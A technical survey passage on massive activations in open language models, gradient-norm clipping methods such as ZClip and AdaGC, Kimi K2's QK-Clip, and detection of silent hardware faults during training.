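In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 27 open models. Their main comparison covers 24 models from eight families, and the other three are instruction-tuned versions. The table shows ten of the 24. Each peak comes from one representative layer, and some models have a higher peak elsewhere. The ratios are calculated from the published peaks and medians.

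| Model | Peak | Median for the same token | Ratio | Passes, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 | 180 | No |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 | 740 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | No |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,600 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 | No |
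| Ling-mini, 20 trillion tokens | 10,240 | 1.32 | 7,800 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 | Yes |

By the survey's count, 20 of the 24 models meet the criterion. Chen and colleagues describe two ways of failing it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the peak is large but so are the other coordinates of the same token, which keeps the ratio below 1,000. The three failing Qwen3.5 models have much smaller activations overall. Their listed peaks are still above 100, so the ratio rules them out too. (For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the listed peak comes from the final normalization layer's output, not from the residual stream.)

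Whether Qwen2.5-1.5B fails may depend on the comparison set. Sun and colleagues compare the peak with the median of the whole hidden state, which includes every token in the text, while Chen and colleagues use the median of only the token that carries the peak. For this model, the survey also lists 1.37 as the cut-off for the top 10% of activations. That cut-off presumably covers all tokens in the layer, because at least half the values in a set with a median of 13.9 would exceed 1.37. The median across all tokens would then be below 1.37 and the peak more than 5,800 times that median, so the model would probably pass under the original definition.

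Two of the 20 models counted as passing have ratios below 1,000 in the table. A different token in the same layer might meet the criterion, but the published figures confirm only the other 18 passes.

An and colleagues divide by the mean magnitude instead of the median, which reintroduces mild masking. In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state of about 40,000 activations, the four massive activations add about 0.14 to the mean, which raises the cut-off by about 136.

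Models that fail the criterion are also not always easy to quantize. Qwen3.5-0.8B fails it and had the smallest relative error of eight models that Chen and colleagues quantized to 8 bits, but Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also fail it and had much larger errors.

### Peaks within and between families

Within a family, larger models mostly had larger peaks, but the differences between families were much larger. Among Qwen models of similar size, peaks rose from version 2.5 to version 3 and fell sharply in version 3.5. Two mixture-of-experts models had peaks 14 and 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size from the same family, though two pairs are too few to show that the architecture is the cause.

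An absolute limit on activation size is therefore hard to transfer between models. A limit of 40,000 would be just above the peak of Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-27B-it normally peaks at 17 times that limit, while an activation in Qwen3.5-9B could grow to 40 times the model's normal peak without triggering an alarm.

Limits carry over better from a model to its fine-tuned versions. Instruction tuning left the peak at 7,968 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and raised it only from 13,248 to 13,312 in the 7B version. In the 32B version, the peak fell from 30,848 to 22,144, mainly because of changes in the late layers. Sun and colleagues also found that instruction tuning mostly preserved the positions and values of massive activations, although those at line breaks disappeared in Mixtral-8x7B.

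The measured peak also depends on the test procedure. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* reports that the largest early-layer activation in Qwen2.5-7B averages 9,057 over 100 texts. Chen and colleagues' figure of 13,248 for the same model is a maximum over all layers and 5,000 texts. The last layers often cancel the massive activation, so a test of only the final hidden state could miss it. In LLaMA3.1-8B, the value is −300.5 in an early layer, and a late layer produces 299.75 at the same coordinate.

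Massive activations also develop at different depths. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* describes them as appearing abruptly in one layer and links the jump to that layer's normalization and weights. Chen and colleagues saw such jumps in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, but in Qwen3.5 and Gemma the peak grew more gradually across layers.

The survey also includes four checkpoints of Ling-mini, whose peak rose 34% over training, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 9,024 after 10 trillion, 9,600 after 15 trillion and 10,240 after 20 trillion. The last two increases, of 6% and 7%, are within the variation of up to about 10% that Chen and colleagues found when they remeasured four other models on random samples of 1,000 texts. However, all four Ling-mini checkpoints processed the same texts, so the upward trend is more credible than this comparison suggests.

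### A curve with five parameters

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, studied the whole course of training. They used Pythia, a family of nine models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, for which the research group EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints each. At each checkpoint they tested, they divided the largest activation in every layer by the median and averaged this ratio over ten texts. They then fitted a curve to each layer:

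ratio at step t = A e^(−κx) log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

The paper writes λ for κ, but λ already stands for weight decay here. Each part of the formula has its own effect:

- γ converts training steps into the curve's own time scale x. Halving γ stretches the curve over twice as many steps.
- t₀ sets where on the curve training begins. If it is below 1, the logarithm is negative at first and the ratio starts below K.
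- log(x) produces a rise that is steep at first and then slows down.
- e^(−κx) eventually cancels this rise, and does so sooner when κ is larger.
- A sets the height of the rise.
- K is the level that the ratio approaches after very long training.

The ratio peaks when κx log(x) = 1. If γ = 0.0001 and t₀ = 1, then κ = 0.1 puts the peak at x = 5.73, or step 47,300, and κ = 0.01 puts it at about step 285,000, roughly twice the length of Pythia's training. The same formula can therefore describe layers where the ratio peaks early and layers where it is still rising when training ends. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found both patterns. The ratio usually peaked early in the first and last few layers, but in most middle layers it was still rising at the last checkpoint, after 143,000 steps.

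The curve explained 98.4% of the variation over training, on average across 188 layers. This is a close fit, but the researchers chose the five parameters after seeing the entire run, so the fit does not show that the first part of a run predicts the rest.

The criterion of a magnitude above 100 and 1,000 times the median does not suit every model size. In the smallest Pythia model after training, the largest activations were below 100, and the ratio of the largest to the median was only 83. A few activations still clearly stood out, as they did in the 12-billion-parameter model, where the ratio reached 3,200. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues therefore dropped the thresholds and tracked the largest activation in each layer.

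They also tried to predict the five parameters from a model's architectural properties, such as width and number of attention heads. On held-out layers, their best method explained 85% of the variation in K but only about 6% of the variation in γ, which strongly influences when the peak occurs. All the layers came from the Pythia family, so predictions for other families could be worse.

### Weight decay and the later decline

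The ratio of a massive activation to the median can rise because the massive activation grows or because the median shrinks. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, measured the two separately in a model with 51 million parameters. In one layer, the ratio climbed steadily to about 400 over 40,000 steps. The massive activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the ratio kept rising because the median fell faster.

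A model can therefore start to meet the 1,000-times condition without any activation growing. If the largest activation stays at 450 while the median falls from 0.5 to 0.41, the ratio rises from 900 to about 1,100.

To find out why activations shrink late in training, McClendon and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint where activations were near their peak. They ran 8,000 more steps with weight decay and 8,000 without it, using the same examples in the same order. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate followed its planned decrease. In these runs, weight decay caused the decline in the median. The evidence that it also caused the massive activation to decline is weaker, because the massive activation only levelled off at a constant learning rate.

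They then trained with four values of weight decay λ between 0.05 and 0.4. With stronger decay, the massive activation peaked earlier and at a lower value. The peak's height was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so doubling the decay reduced it by about 30%. With no weight decay, the activation did not peak within the run.

Their explanation is a balance of forces. Certain rows of the weight matrices write to the massive activation's coordinate. Let w be the overall size of these rows, and suppose the activation's magnitude m is proportional to w.

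1. AdamW's updates push w upwards, while weight decay pulls it down by an amount proportional to λw.
2. Suppose that the upward push weakens as the activation grows, in proportion to 1/m.
3. Growth stops when push and pull are equal, at 1/m ∝ λm.
4. This gives m ∝ λ^(−1/2).

McClendon and colleagues chose the 1/m in step 2 to match the measured peaks, so the sweep does not test it independently. The sweep is evidence against a push of constant strength, which would make the peak proportional to 1/λ, so doubling the decay would halve it. But the random-walk model of weight growth also gives λ^(−1/2), so the exponent alone cannot establish the mechanism.

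The balance also does not explain the decline in the activation. At λ = 0.1, w rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation shrank, and the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues do not know why. An engineer who monitored only these weights would have seen steady growth throughout and missed the decline.

The timing in this small model can't be used to predict the timing in larger ones. Its massive activation peaked after about one billion training tokens, while Ling-mini's was still growing after 20 trillion.

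### Different coordinates in every run

McClendon and colleagues also compared runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They list the three largest coordinates at the sink token:

| Model | Seed | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 51 million parameters | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51 million parameters | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia-410m | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
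| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

The three Pythia runs share no coordinate, and the two smaller runs share only coordinate 399. The layer where the large values first appear and the position of the sink token also vary between seeds. As with BERT's outlier dimensions, a list of coordinates from one run therefore can't be reused for another, even with the same architecture and data.

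Within a training run, the coordinates with the largest activations settle early. In Pythia-410m, the three that ranked highest at the end of training were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the smaller model, the largest value moved from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. The leading coordinates were also the same across ten unrelated texts.

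Because the coordinates of massive activations vary so much between training runs, a match between two models is a clue that one comes from the other. Sun and colleagues found massive activations at coordinate 2070 in both Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and suggest that Mistral may have built the second model from the first.

The values below the top three are less stable. Between training steps 16,000 and 143,000, many of the other large coordinates in Pythia-410m shrank, and the top three's share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. McClendon and colleagues could not find what determines which coordinates stay large.

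The large coordinates also partly substitute for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the top three lowered the average share of attention going to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Testing them one at a time would therefore underestimate their importance.

### Comparing a value with its expected curve

Since healthy activations change during training, an alarm could compare each measurement with the value expected at that step:

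z(t) = (measured value − expected value at step t) / spread of healthy runs at step t

An alarm that compares the largest activation with its expected value at each training step would avoid the problem of a single fixed threshold and could detect a slow drift that a test against recent steps would miss. The expected values would have to come from earlier healthy runs with the same architecture, learning rate schedule and weight decay. The λ^(−1/2) rule might help adjust them for a different weight decay, but the evidence for it comes from one small model. The alarm would also have to search all coordinates for the largest activation, because its coordinate changes with the seed.

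The test texts should stay the same at every check, so that differences between texts don't add random error to comparisons between steps. In Pythia, the ratio varied by 4% to 7% between texts, so averaging over ten new texts at each check would leave random error of about 2%.

The spread between healthy runs is harder to obtain because it requires several complete runs with different seeds. EleutherAI has released such repeats for Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, but repeating a much larger run just to calibrate an alarm would be very expensive. The small gaps between the fitted curves and the Pythia measurements don't measure this spread, because each curve was fitted to the same run it is compared with.

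The alarm would also need frequent measurements. When McClendon and colleagues doubled the massive activation in their small model, the sink token's root mean square rose, but 73% of the excess disappeared within 300 steps of further training. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so measuring only at checkpoints could miss such a disturbance.

Neither of the two training studies tested such an alarm. Both fitted their curves to completed runs. McClendon and colleagues deliberately disturbed training to study how it responds, but did not measure detection or false positive rates. A proper test would need runs that went wrong as well as healthy ones, because an unusual curve may be harmless. The run without weight decay in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* had activations above 12,000 and would probably have triggered the alarm. An engineer investigating it would likely have found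 a changed training setting, which they could have read from the configuration file.

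## Running z-scores on the gradient norm during training

Outlier tests on the gradient norm are already used during training, and many respond automatically. When the norm is too large, the training software shrinks the gradient before updating the weights. The simplest method uses a fixed limit, while newer ones compare the norm with its recent values.

### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. Training recovers from some spikes without help, but others ruin the run. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen et al., 2025) describes two cases in which spikes wasted computation. Google's engineers saw more than 20 spikes while training the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM. Each time, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and skipped several hundred batches of data. Spikes in another model, with 65 billion parameters, added 30 days of training and 129 megawatt-hours of electricity use.

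Spikes are hard to trace to one cause. When Google's engineers replayed a batch that had set off a spike, the spike did not reliably return, so they suspected a rare combination of batch and optimizer state. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) list bad data, hardware faults, low numerical precision and poor optimizer settings as common causes in *AdaGC*. In their own training, one spike disappeared when they resumed with the same data and random seed, because tiny rounding differences in the attention computation were enough to avoid it.

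In Wang and colleagues' experiments, loss spikes consistently coincided with abrupt changes in the gradient norm. In plain SGD, the step length is the gradient norm times the learning rate. The norm is less closely tied to step length in AdamW, which divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size. Doubling every gradient throughout a run would leave AdamW's steps almost unchanged, but a sudden jump can still enlarge them because the estimate adjusts slowly.

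Suppose the gradient of one weight is suddenly 100 times its usual size. AdamW's average of recent gradients typically gives the newest one a share of 0.1. Its average of squared gradients gives the newest one a share of 1 − β₂, where β₂ is a setting that controls how long this average remembers. The next step is then roughly

η × (0.1 × 100) / √(1 + (1 − β₂) × 100²)

This comes to 3.0η with β₂ = 0.999 and 0.45η with β₂ = 0.95. A weight with purely random gradients typically moves by about 0.23η, so with the longer averaging at β₂ = 0.999, the jump produces a step 13 times the usual size. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency in a small mixture-of-experts model, which had repeated loss spikes at β₂ = 0.999 and fewer problems at 0.95. The extreme gradient also stays in both averages for many steps, so most methods clip it before AdamW uses it.

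### How a fixed limit goes stale

Standard clipping sets a limit c on the gradient norm. If the norm is larger than c, the software multiplies the whole gradient by c / norm, which shortens it without changing its direction. Developers of language models often choose c = 1.0.

Kumar and colleagues give an example of how this fixed limit can stop working. Early in training, the norm averages 0.8. A gradient with a norm of 1.2 exceeds the limit, and clipping reduces it to 1.0. Later the average falls to 0.2, and a gradient with a norm of 0.9 is not clipped, even though it is 4.5 times the average and the first was only 1.5 times. The second gradient is more disruptive because AdamW responds to sudden changes in relative size.

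A fixed limit can still be good enough. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a training run that clipped the gradient norm at 1.0 and skipped five optimizer steps whenever the norm exceeded 5. After the early phase, clipping acted on only 0.16% of steps, always one at a time, and the norm recovered immediately. The skip rule fired twice in the whole run, at norms of 5.78 and 6.88. The paper attributes the isolated spikes to odd batches, such as text with few distinct tokens, rather than to instability. Clipping these gradients therefore did the run little harm.

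### ZClip step by step

ZClip replaces the fixed limit with a running z-score of the gradient norm. For a norm g, it works as follows:

1. During the first 25 steps, record the norms without changing any gradients. Compute their mean μ and variance v.
2. At each later step, compute z = (g − μ) / √v.
3. If z is at most 2.5, leave the gradient alone. Unusually small norms never trigger the rule.
4. If z is above 2.5, shorten the gradient to a new norm g* = μ + (2.5² / z) × √v.
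5. Update the statistics with the norm after any clipping:

new μ = 0.97 × old μ + 0.03 × g*

new v = 0.97 × old v + 0.03 × (g* − new μ)²

The factor α = 0.97 halves a step's influence about every 23 steps, so each gradient norm is effectively compared with those from the last few dozen steps.

In the example above, the late average was 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.05, a norm of 0.9 has a z-score of (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.05 = 14. Step 4 gives g* = 0.2 + (6.25 / 14) × 0.05, or about 0.22. ZClip therefore cuts the gradient to about a quarter of its length, while the fixed limit would not have changed it.

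Kumar and colleagues call step 4 reciprocal clipping. The further out a norm lies, the closer its clipped value is to the mean. A norm exactly at the threshold of 0.325 stays unchanged, while the norm of 0.9 is clipped to a value below 0.325. They also tried clipping every flagged norm to the threshold and clipping every one to the mean. Clipping to the threshold left one small loss spike. The choice made little difference to the final loss, which was 2.19 for the threshold version and 2.18 for the other two.

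Step 5 protects the test from masking. In the example, the clipped value leaves the mean and standard deviation almost unchanged, so the cut-off for the next step stays at about 0.32. Updating with the original 0.9 would have raised the cut-off to 0.54. Leaving flagged steps out entirely would make the statistics drift low, and the rule would clip too much.

This protection has a drawback when the norm changes abruptly and permanently. If the norm jumped from 0.2 to 0.9 and stayed there, ZClip would record values near 0.22 at every step. Its mean would settle between 0.22 and 0.23 and its standard deviation would shrink towards zero, so it would flag every later step. AdamW would largely cancel the effect of scaling every gradient down by a constant factor, but the z-score would no longer distinguish one step from another.

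### When a spike enters its own statistics

The equations in the main text of the ZClip paper differ from its algorithm listing in the order of the steps. The equations first add the new norm to the mean and variance, and then compute its z-score from the result. With this order the z-score has a ceiling, much like the ceiling for small samples. The new variance is at least (1 − α) × (g − μ)², so

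z ≤ (g − μ) / √((1 − α)(g − μ)²) = 1/√(1 − α)

For α = 0.97, no norm can score above 5.8, however large it is. The norm of 0.9 would score 5.3 instead of 14, which is still above the threshold, so the rule would fire, but ZClip would reduce the norm to 0.37 instead of 0.22. At α = 0.84 or below, no norm could score above 2.5, so the rule could never fire.

The algorithm listing avoids the problem by scoring each norm against the statistics from earlier steps and updating them afterwards, as in the five steps above. Implementing ZClip from the equations alone would give a weaker method.

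### Results with one billion parameters

Kumar and colleagues tested ZClip on a Llama-style model with about one billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. They compared it with a fixed limit, no clipping, and AutoClip, an older adaptive method first developed for separating audio sources. AutoClip sets its limit at a chosen percentile of all earlier gradient norms. All four runs in this table used a maximum learning rate of 0.001. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense on which guessing scores about 25%.

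| Method | Loss spikes | Test loss | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 12 | 2.90 | 31.01% |
| Fixed limit of 1.0 | 6 | 2.33 | 43.01% |
| AutoClip | 0 | 2.20 | 48.10% |
| ZClip | 0 | 2.18 | 49.30% |

Both adaptive methods clearly beat the fixed limit here. The evidence that ZClip is better than AutoClip is weak, because their losses differ by 0.02, about as much as the loss changed when Kumar and colleagues varied ZClip's threshold.

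A few extreme norms hardly affect a percentile, which is an advantage over a mean. AutoClip's weakness is that it takes the percentile over the full history, so its threshold can be slow to adapt. If the norm stays near 0.8 for 5,000 steps and then drops to near 0.2, the 90th percentile stays near 0.8 for another 45,000 steps, until the early steps make up less than a tenth of the total. The ZClip experiments lasted only about 12,000 steps, too few to show how much this matters in a long run.

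The advantage over a fixed limit depended heavily on the learning rate:

| Maximum learning rate | Training loss, fixed limit | Training loss, ZClip | HellaSwag, fixed limit | HellaSwag, ZClip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7.28 | 5.91 | 25.89% | 25.27% |
| 0.003 | 5.14 | 2.14 | 25.60% | 50.82% |
| 0.001 | 2.34 | 2.18 | 43.01% | 49.30% |
| 0.0005 | 2.27 | 2.24 | 45.27% | 45.62% |
| 0.0001 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 33.92% | 34.12% |

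At a learning rate of 0.003, the run with a fixed limit failed and the run with ZClip gave the best loss in the table. The ZClip run matched the final loss of the best fixed-limit run, which used a rate of 0.0005, with 18.6 billion fewer tokens. The paper gives the ZClip threshold for this result as 2.0 in one place and 2.5 in another. At 0.005, both methods failed. The gradient norm stayed high, and a test for brief departures from normal cannot help much with that. Both methods clipped continuously, and neither model did better than guessing on HellaSwag.

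These experiments also used β₂ = 0.999, which makes AdamW more vulnerable to a single large gradient than β₂ = 0.95 does. A fixed limit might have done better at 0.95, so ZClip's advantage may be smaller at that setting.

### The threshold and the normal distribution

Kumar and colleagues chose a threshold of 2.5 by trying six values at a learning rate of 0.001. Thresholds from 1.5 to 3.0 produced no loss spikes, while 3.5 and 4.0 produced one each. The training loss was lowest at 2.0 and 2.5, but ranged only from 2.180 to 2.202. Changing α between 0.90 and 0.99 also produced no spikes.

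If healthy gradient norms were normally distributed, about 0.6% of them would exceed a z-score of 2.5, producing roughly 75 false flags in a run of 12,000 steps. That would be a nuisance if each flag alerted an engineer, but a false flag in ZClip does little harm. With a mean norm of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, ZClip shortens a gradient with a z-score of 2.6 by only 3%.

The true false positive rate is probably higher, because gradient norms are not quite normal. Kumar and colleagues examined two windows of 135 steps. In the early one, from step 500 to 635, the norms had a longer upper tail and failed the normality tests. In the later one, from step 3,050 to 3,185, a Shapiro–Wilk test gave a p-value of 0.0508, just above the usual 0.05 limit for rejecting a normal distribution. This borderline result from a small sample does not establish that the norms are normal. The method does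 not need them to be, because its threshold came from comparing training runs and a moderate error in the false positive rate does little harm.

### Independent comparisons

Two groups have tested ZClip on other models, both while presenting their own clipping methods. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 160 billion tokens at a high learning rate of 0.0045. They counted 54 loss spikes with a fixed clipping limit of 1.0, eight with ZClip and one with their method, AdaGC. ZClip made training more stable but did not clearly improve accuracy. The fixed limit and ZClip both averaged 48.42% on nine benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt, while AdaGC averaged 50.37%.

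In *CAST*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a 19-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model for 5,000 steps. They set β₂ to 0.95 and gave ZClip an additional fixed limit of 1. They counted a spike whenever the gradient norm before clipping was more than twice the median of the previous 100 steps.

| Method | Validation loss | Largest norm before clipping | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1 | 1.8962 | 15.2 | 38 |
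| ZClip | 1.8937 | 918.8 | 75 |
| AdaGC | 1.8872 | 1.05 | 6 |
| CAST | 1.8738 | 0.55 | 1 |

ZClip reached only a slightly lower loss than the fixed limit, and its run had twice as many spikes. Clipping shrank the gradient with norm 918.8 before it reached the optimizer, but the model had still reached a state that produced a gradient norm about 6,000 times the median. Li and colleagues ran each method only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

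Spike counts from different papers are not comparable because the papers define spikes differently. Wang and colleagues count training losses at least ten standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, counts losses with a robust z-score above 5. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) flags gradient norms above five times the median of the previous 100. In 32 training runs of small bilingual models, this rule flagged 4,089 of 11.6 million updates, or 0.04%. The largest norm was 385, yet no run ended in a numerical failure. The paper warns against using such counts to rank models by stability.

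### Testing parts of the gradient separately

AdaGC and CAST both replace the single norm for the whole gradient with many smaller comparisons. A global norm can hide a local fault. Suppose the global norm averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the gradient of one weight matrix usually has a norm of 0.01. If that matrix's gradient grows tenfold, to 0.1, the global norm rises only to about 0.22 and its z-score stays below 0.5. The same change would be obvious in a comparison with the matrix's own history.

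The opposite problem occurs when one part of the network dominates the global gradient norm. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) describes an agent that revises the optimizer while a model trains. In one run, the agent traced 17 of 18 gradient spikes to the module that encodes the time step. Each time, the global limit on the gradient norm had shortened the updates of every other module too. The agent gave each weight tensor a limit based on its own recent gradient norms and kept the global limit only as a backstop.

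AdaGC keeps a running average of each tensor's gradient norm and clips the tensor's gradient when its norm is more than 4% above that average. Healthy norms often vary by more than 4%, so AdaGC restrains ordinary variation as well as outliers. Like ZClip, it updates the average with clipped norms, so with its default settings the average can rise by at most 0.04% per step and needs at least 1,700 steps to double. To test whether separate limits for each tensor mattered, Wang and colleagues tried a version with one adaptive limit for the whole gradient. Training still had one loss spike with that version and none with separate limits.

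CAST shrinks each matrix's gradient most along its strongest directions, using a limit of 1.3 times a running average. When Li and colleagues replaced this limit with a constant of 0.1, the validation loss rose from 1.8738 to 1.9215. But in a simpler version of the method, a constant limit of 0.1 gave a lower loss than one that decreased on a set schedule.

Other methods divide the gradient differently. *AGGC* (2026) keeps a running average for each group of modules and sets both lower and upper bounds on the gradient. *Training nGPT* (2026) clips each coordinate based on its own history, which can change the gradient's direction.

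None of these comparisons can detect a fault that leaves the gradient looking ordinary. Wang and colleagues describe a failure in which a low-precision attention routine made small errors at every step. The running averages followed the slow drift, so no single gradient stood out. Software bugs can also produce normal-looking gradients from the wrong computation. *Reactive Optimizers* reports an experiment in which an image classifier's training data contained stretches of random images and labels. The first two stretches lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 points, although the agent had added clipping before the second. The agent then wrote a rule that held back batches whose loss was far above that of recent clean batches.

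### Why gradient norms can rise late in training

In the example with means of 0.8 and 0.2, the gradient norm falls as the model improves, but this does not always happen in real runs. In *K2-V2*, the norm drifted upwards until about halfway through training and then fell, but stayed above its initial level.

Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, explains a sharper rise in the last part of long runs. The explanation rests on the balance between gradient updates and weight decay that also sets the equilibrium size of the weights. For a layer directly followed by normalization, with weights w and gradient g, an SGD step adds η²‖g‖² to the squared length of the weights, and weight decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two are equal when

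‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2λ/η)

As the schedule lowers the learning rate η, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm rises. Reducing η tenfold raises the equilibrium ratio by a factor of 3.2. Part of the rise comes from shrinking weights, because halving the weights of a normalized layer leaves its output the same but doubles its gradient. Near the end of training, the actual ratio lags behind its equilibrium value, as the weight norm does.

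Defazio trained a language model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, and its gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the effect. Defazio's fix, AdamC, lowers the weight decay in step with the learning rate. It removed most of the rise and lowered the loss. The late rise was therefore a normal result of the chosen settings, but other settings worked better.

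The theory does not explain every drift in the gradient norm. Transformers rarely have one layer followed directly by normalization, and the argument for AdamW needs further approximations. In the image network ResNet-50, a corrected version of SGD removed the rapid increase at the end of training, but a slower rise throughout training remained.

If the typical norm doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 late in training, a fixed limit of 1.0 that rarely clipped anything before will start to clip about half of all steps. ZClip, like any test that compares each norm with recent steps, adjusts to a gradual rise and does not flag it. Its mean trails a steady trend by only about 32 steps, so if the norm doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 over 10,000 steps, the mean would be less than 0.001 too low.

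### A constant cap on attention logits

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a language model with a trillion parameters from the company Moonshot AI, describes a successful fixed threshold on a different quantity. An attention head compares the query vector of one token with the key vector of another and computes a score, called a logit:

logit = (query · key) / √d

Here d is the length of the two vectors. The softmax function turns the logits into the head's attention weights. Moonshot trained its models with the Muon optimizer, and in a 53-billion-parameter test model the largest logits quickly passed 1,000. Logits this large usually lead to loss spikes, and sometimes a run never recovers.

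Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, caps the logits at 100 by changing the weights that produce them. After each optimizer step, it does the following for every attention head:

1. Take the largest logit S that the head produced on the current batch.
2. If S is at most 100, do nothing.
3. Otherwise, compute γ = 100 / S and multiply the head's query and key weights by √γ each.

Since a logit is a product of a query and a key, the two factors of √γ together multiply it by γ. If S = 125, then γ = 0.8, so both sets of weights shrink by about 11% and the same batch would now give a largest logit of 100. The current step's gradient does not change, but the smaller weights carry over into all later steps. Only a few heads had exploding logits, so QK-Clip rescales those heads individually and leaves the others alone. Kimi K2's heads share one part of their keys. QK-Clip leaves that part unchanged and multiplies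 the matching part of each rescaled head's query weights by the full γ.

In the full training run, the largest logits rose quickly to the cap of 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the steps were done, then fell into a lower, stable range. Moonshot never had to adjust the cap, and the run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Moonshot did not train a second model of this size without the cap, so the number of spikes QK-Clip prevented is unknown.

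A constant probably works better for attention logits than for gradient norms because softmax gives logits a fixed scale. In every model and at every stage of training, the ratio between two tokens' attention weights is e raised to the difference of their logits. A difference of 5 makes one weight about 150 times the other, and a difference of 100 makes it about 10⁴³ times as large. The gradient norm has no fixed scale. Halving the weights of a normalized layer can double it, even though the network still computes the same function.

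The cap is still an indirect measure of the problem, because adding 100 to all the logits for one query would leave its attention weights unchanged but could trigger QK-Clip. Some models may not need a cap. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found no exploding logits in a model with normalization inside its attention blocks. Moonshot could not use the usual form of this normalization because Kimi K2's attention design never computes the full keys during inference.

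## Detecting hardware faults by out-of-range values

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Memory chips usually store extra bits that reveal most storage errors, but these bits do not detect arithmetic errors. Such errors are rare on any one chip, but large training runs use thousands of chips for months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. An outlier test can detect these errors only when they produce unusual values.

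### What one flipped bit does

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the exponent bits encode the integer E and the fraction bits the integer f, the number is

value = ± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + f/128)

The closest match to 0.02 has E = 121 and f = 36. The table shows what happens when a fault flips a single bit.

| Flipped bit | New value |
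|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | 7 × 10³⁶ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.32 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0.08 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.01 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.028 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0201 |
| Sign bit | −0.02 |

Any range check catches a change to 7 × 10³⁶, but none can catch a change to 0.01, which is an ordinary weight. If the model's weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the cut-off of 6.9 standard deviations for seven billion weights is 0.138. This cut-off catches two of the 16 possible bit flips, those that produce 7 × 10³⁶ and 0.32. It misses the flip to 0.08, which is only four standard deviations out, and the other 13, which leave the weight between −0.02 and 0.03.

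Many of the flips that a range check misses do little harm. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, trained a 60-million-parameter language model for 1,000 steps. In a tenth of the steps, they flipped a chosen bit in some of the inputs to matrix multiplications. Flipping a fraction bit, the sign bit or one of the three lowest exponent bits had no measurable effect on the final loss. Flips in the next two exponent bits raised the loss, and flips in the top three produced NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. In a second experiment, however, even runs with a normal loss ended with weights that differed from those of a fault-free run.

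### Range restriction in finished networks

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, describe a method called Ranger that limits the damage from large errors when a trained network is in use:

1. Run about 20% of the training data through the network and record the range of values after each activation function, such as ReLU.
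2. Use the extremes as bounds. In later use, replace any value outside them with the nearest bound.
3. Apply the same bounds to operations that directly follow and cannot enlarge the values, such as max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values.

The third step matters because a fault can occur between two activation functions. In the paper's example, the first function has a bound of 10 and the second a bound of 1,000. A fault raises a pooling output from 2 to 1,026. Bounds on the activation functions alone reduce this value only to 1,000, but a bound on the pooling output reduces it to 10. The value is still wrong, but the network can often tolerate an error of that size.

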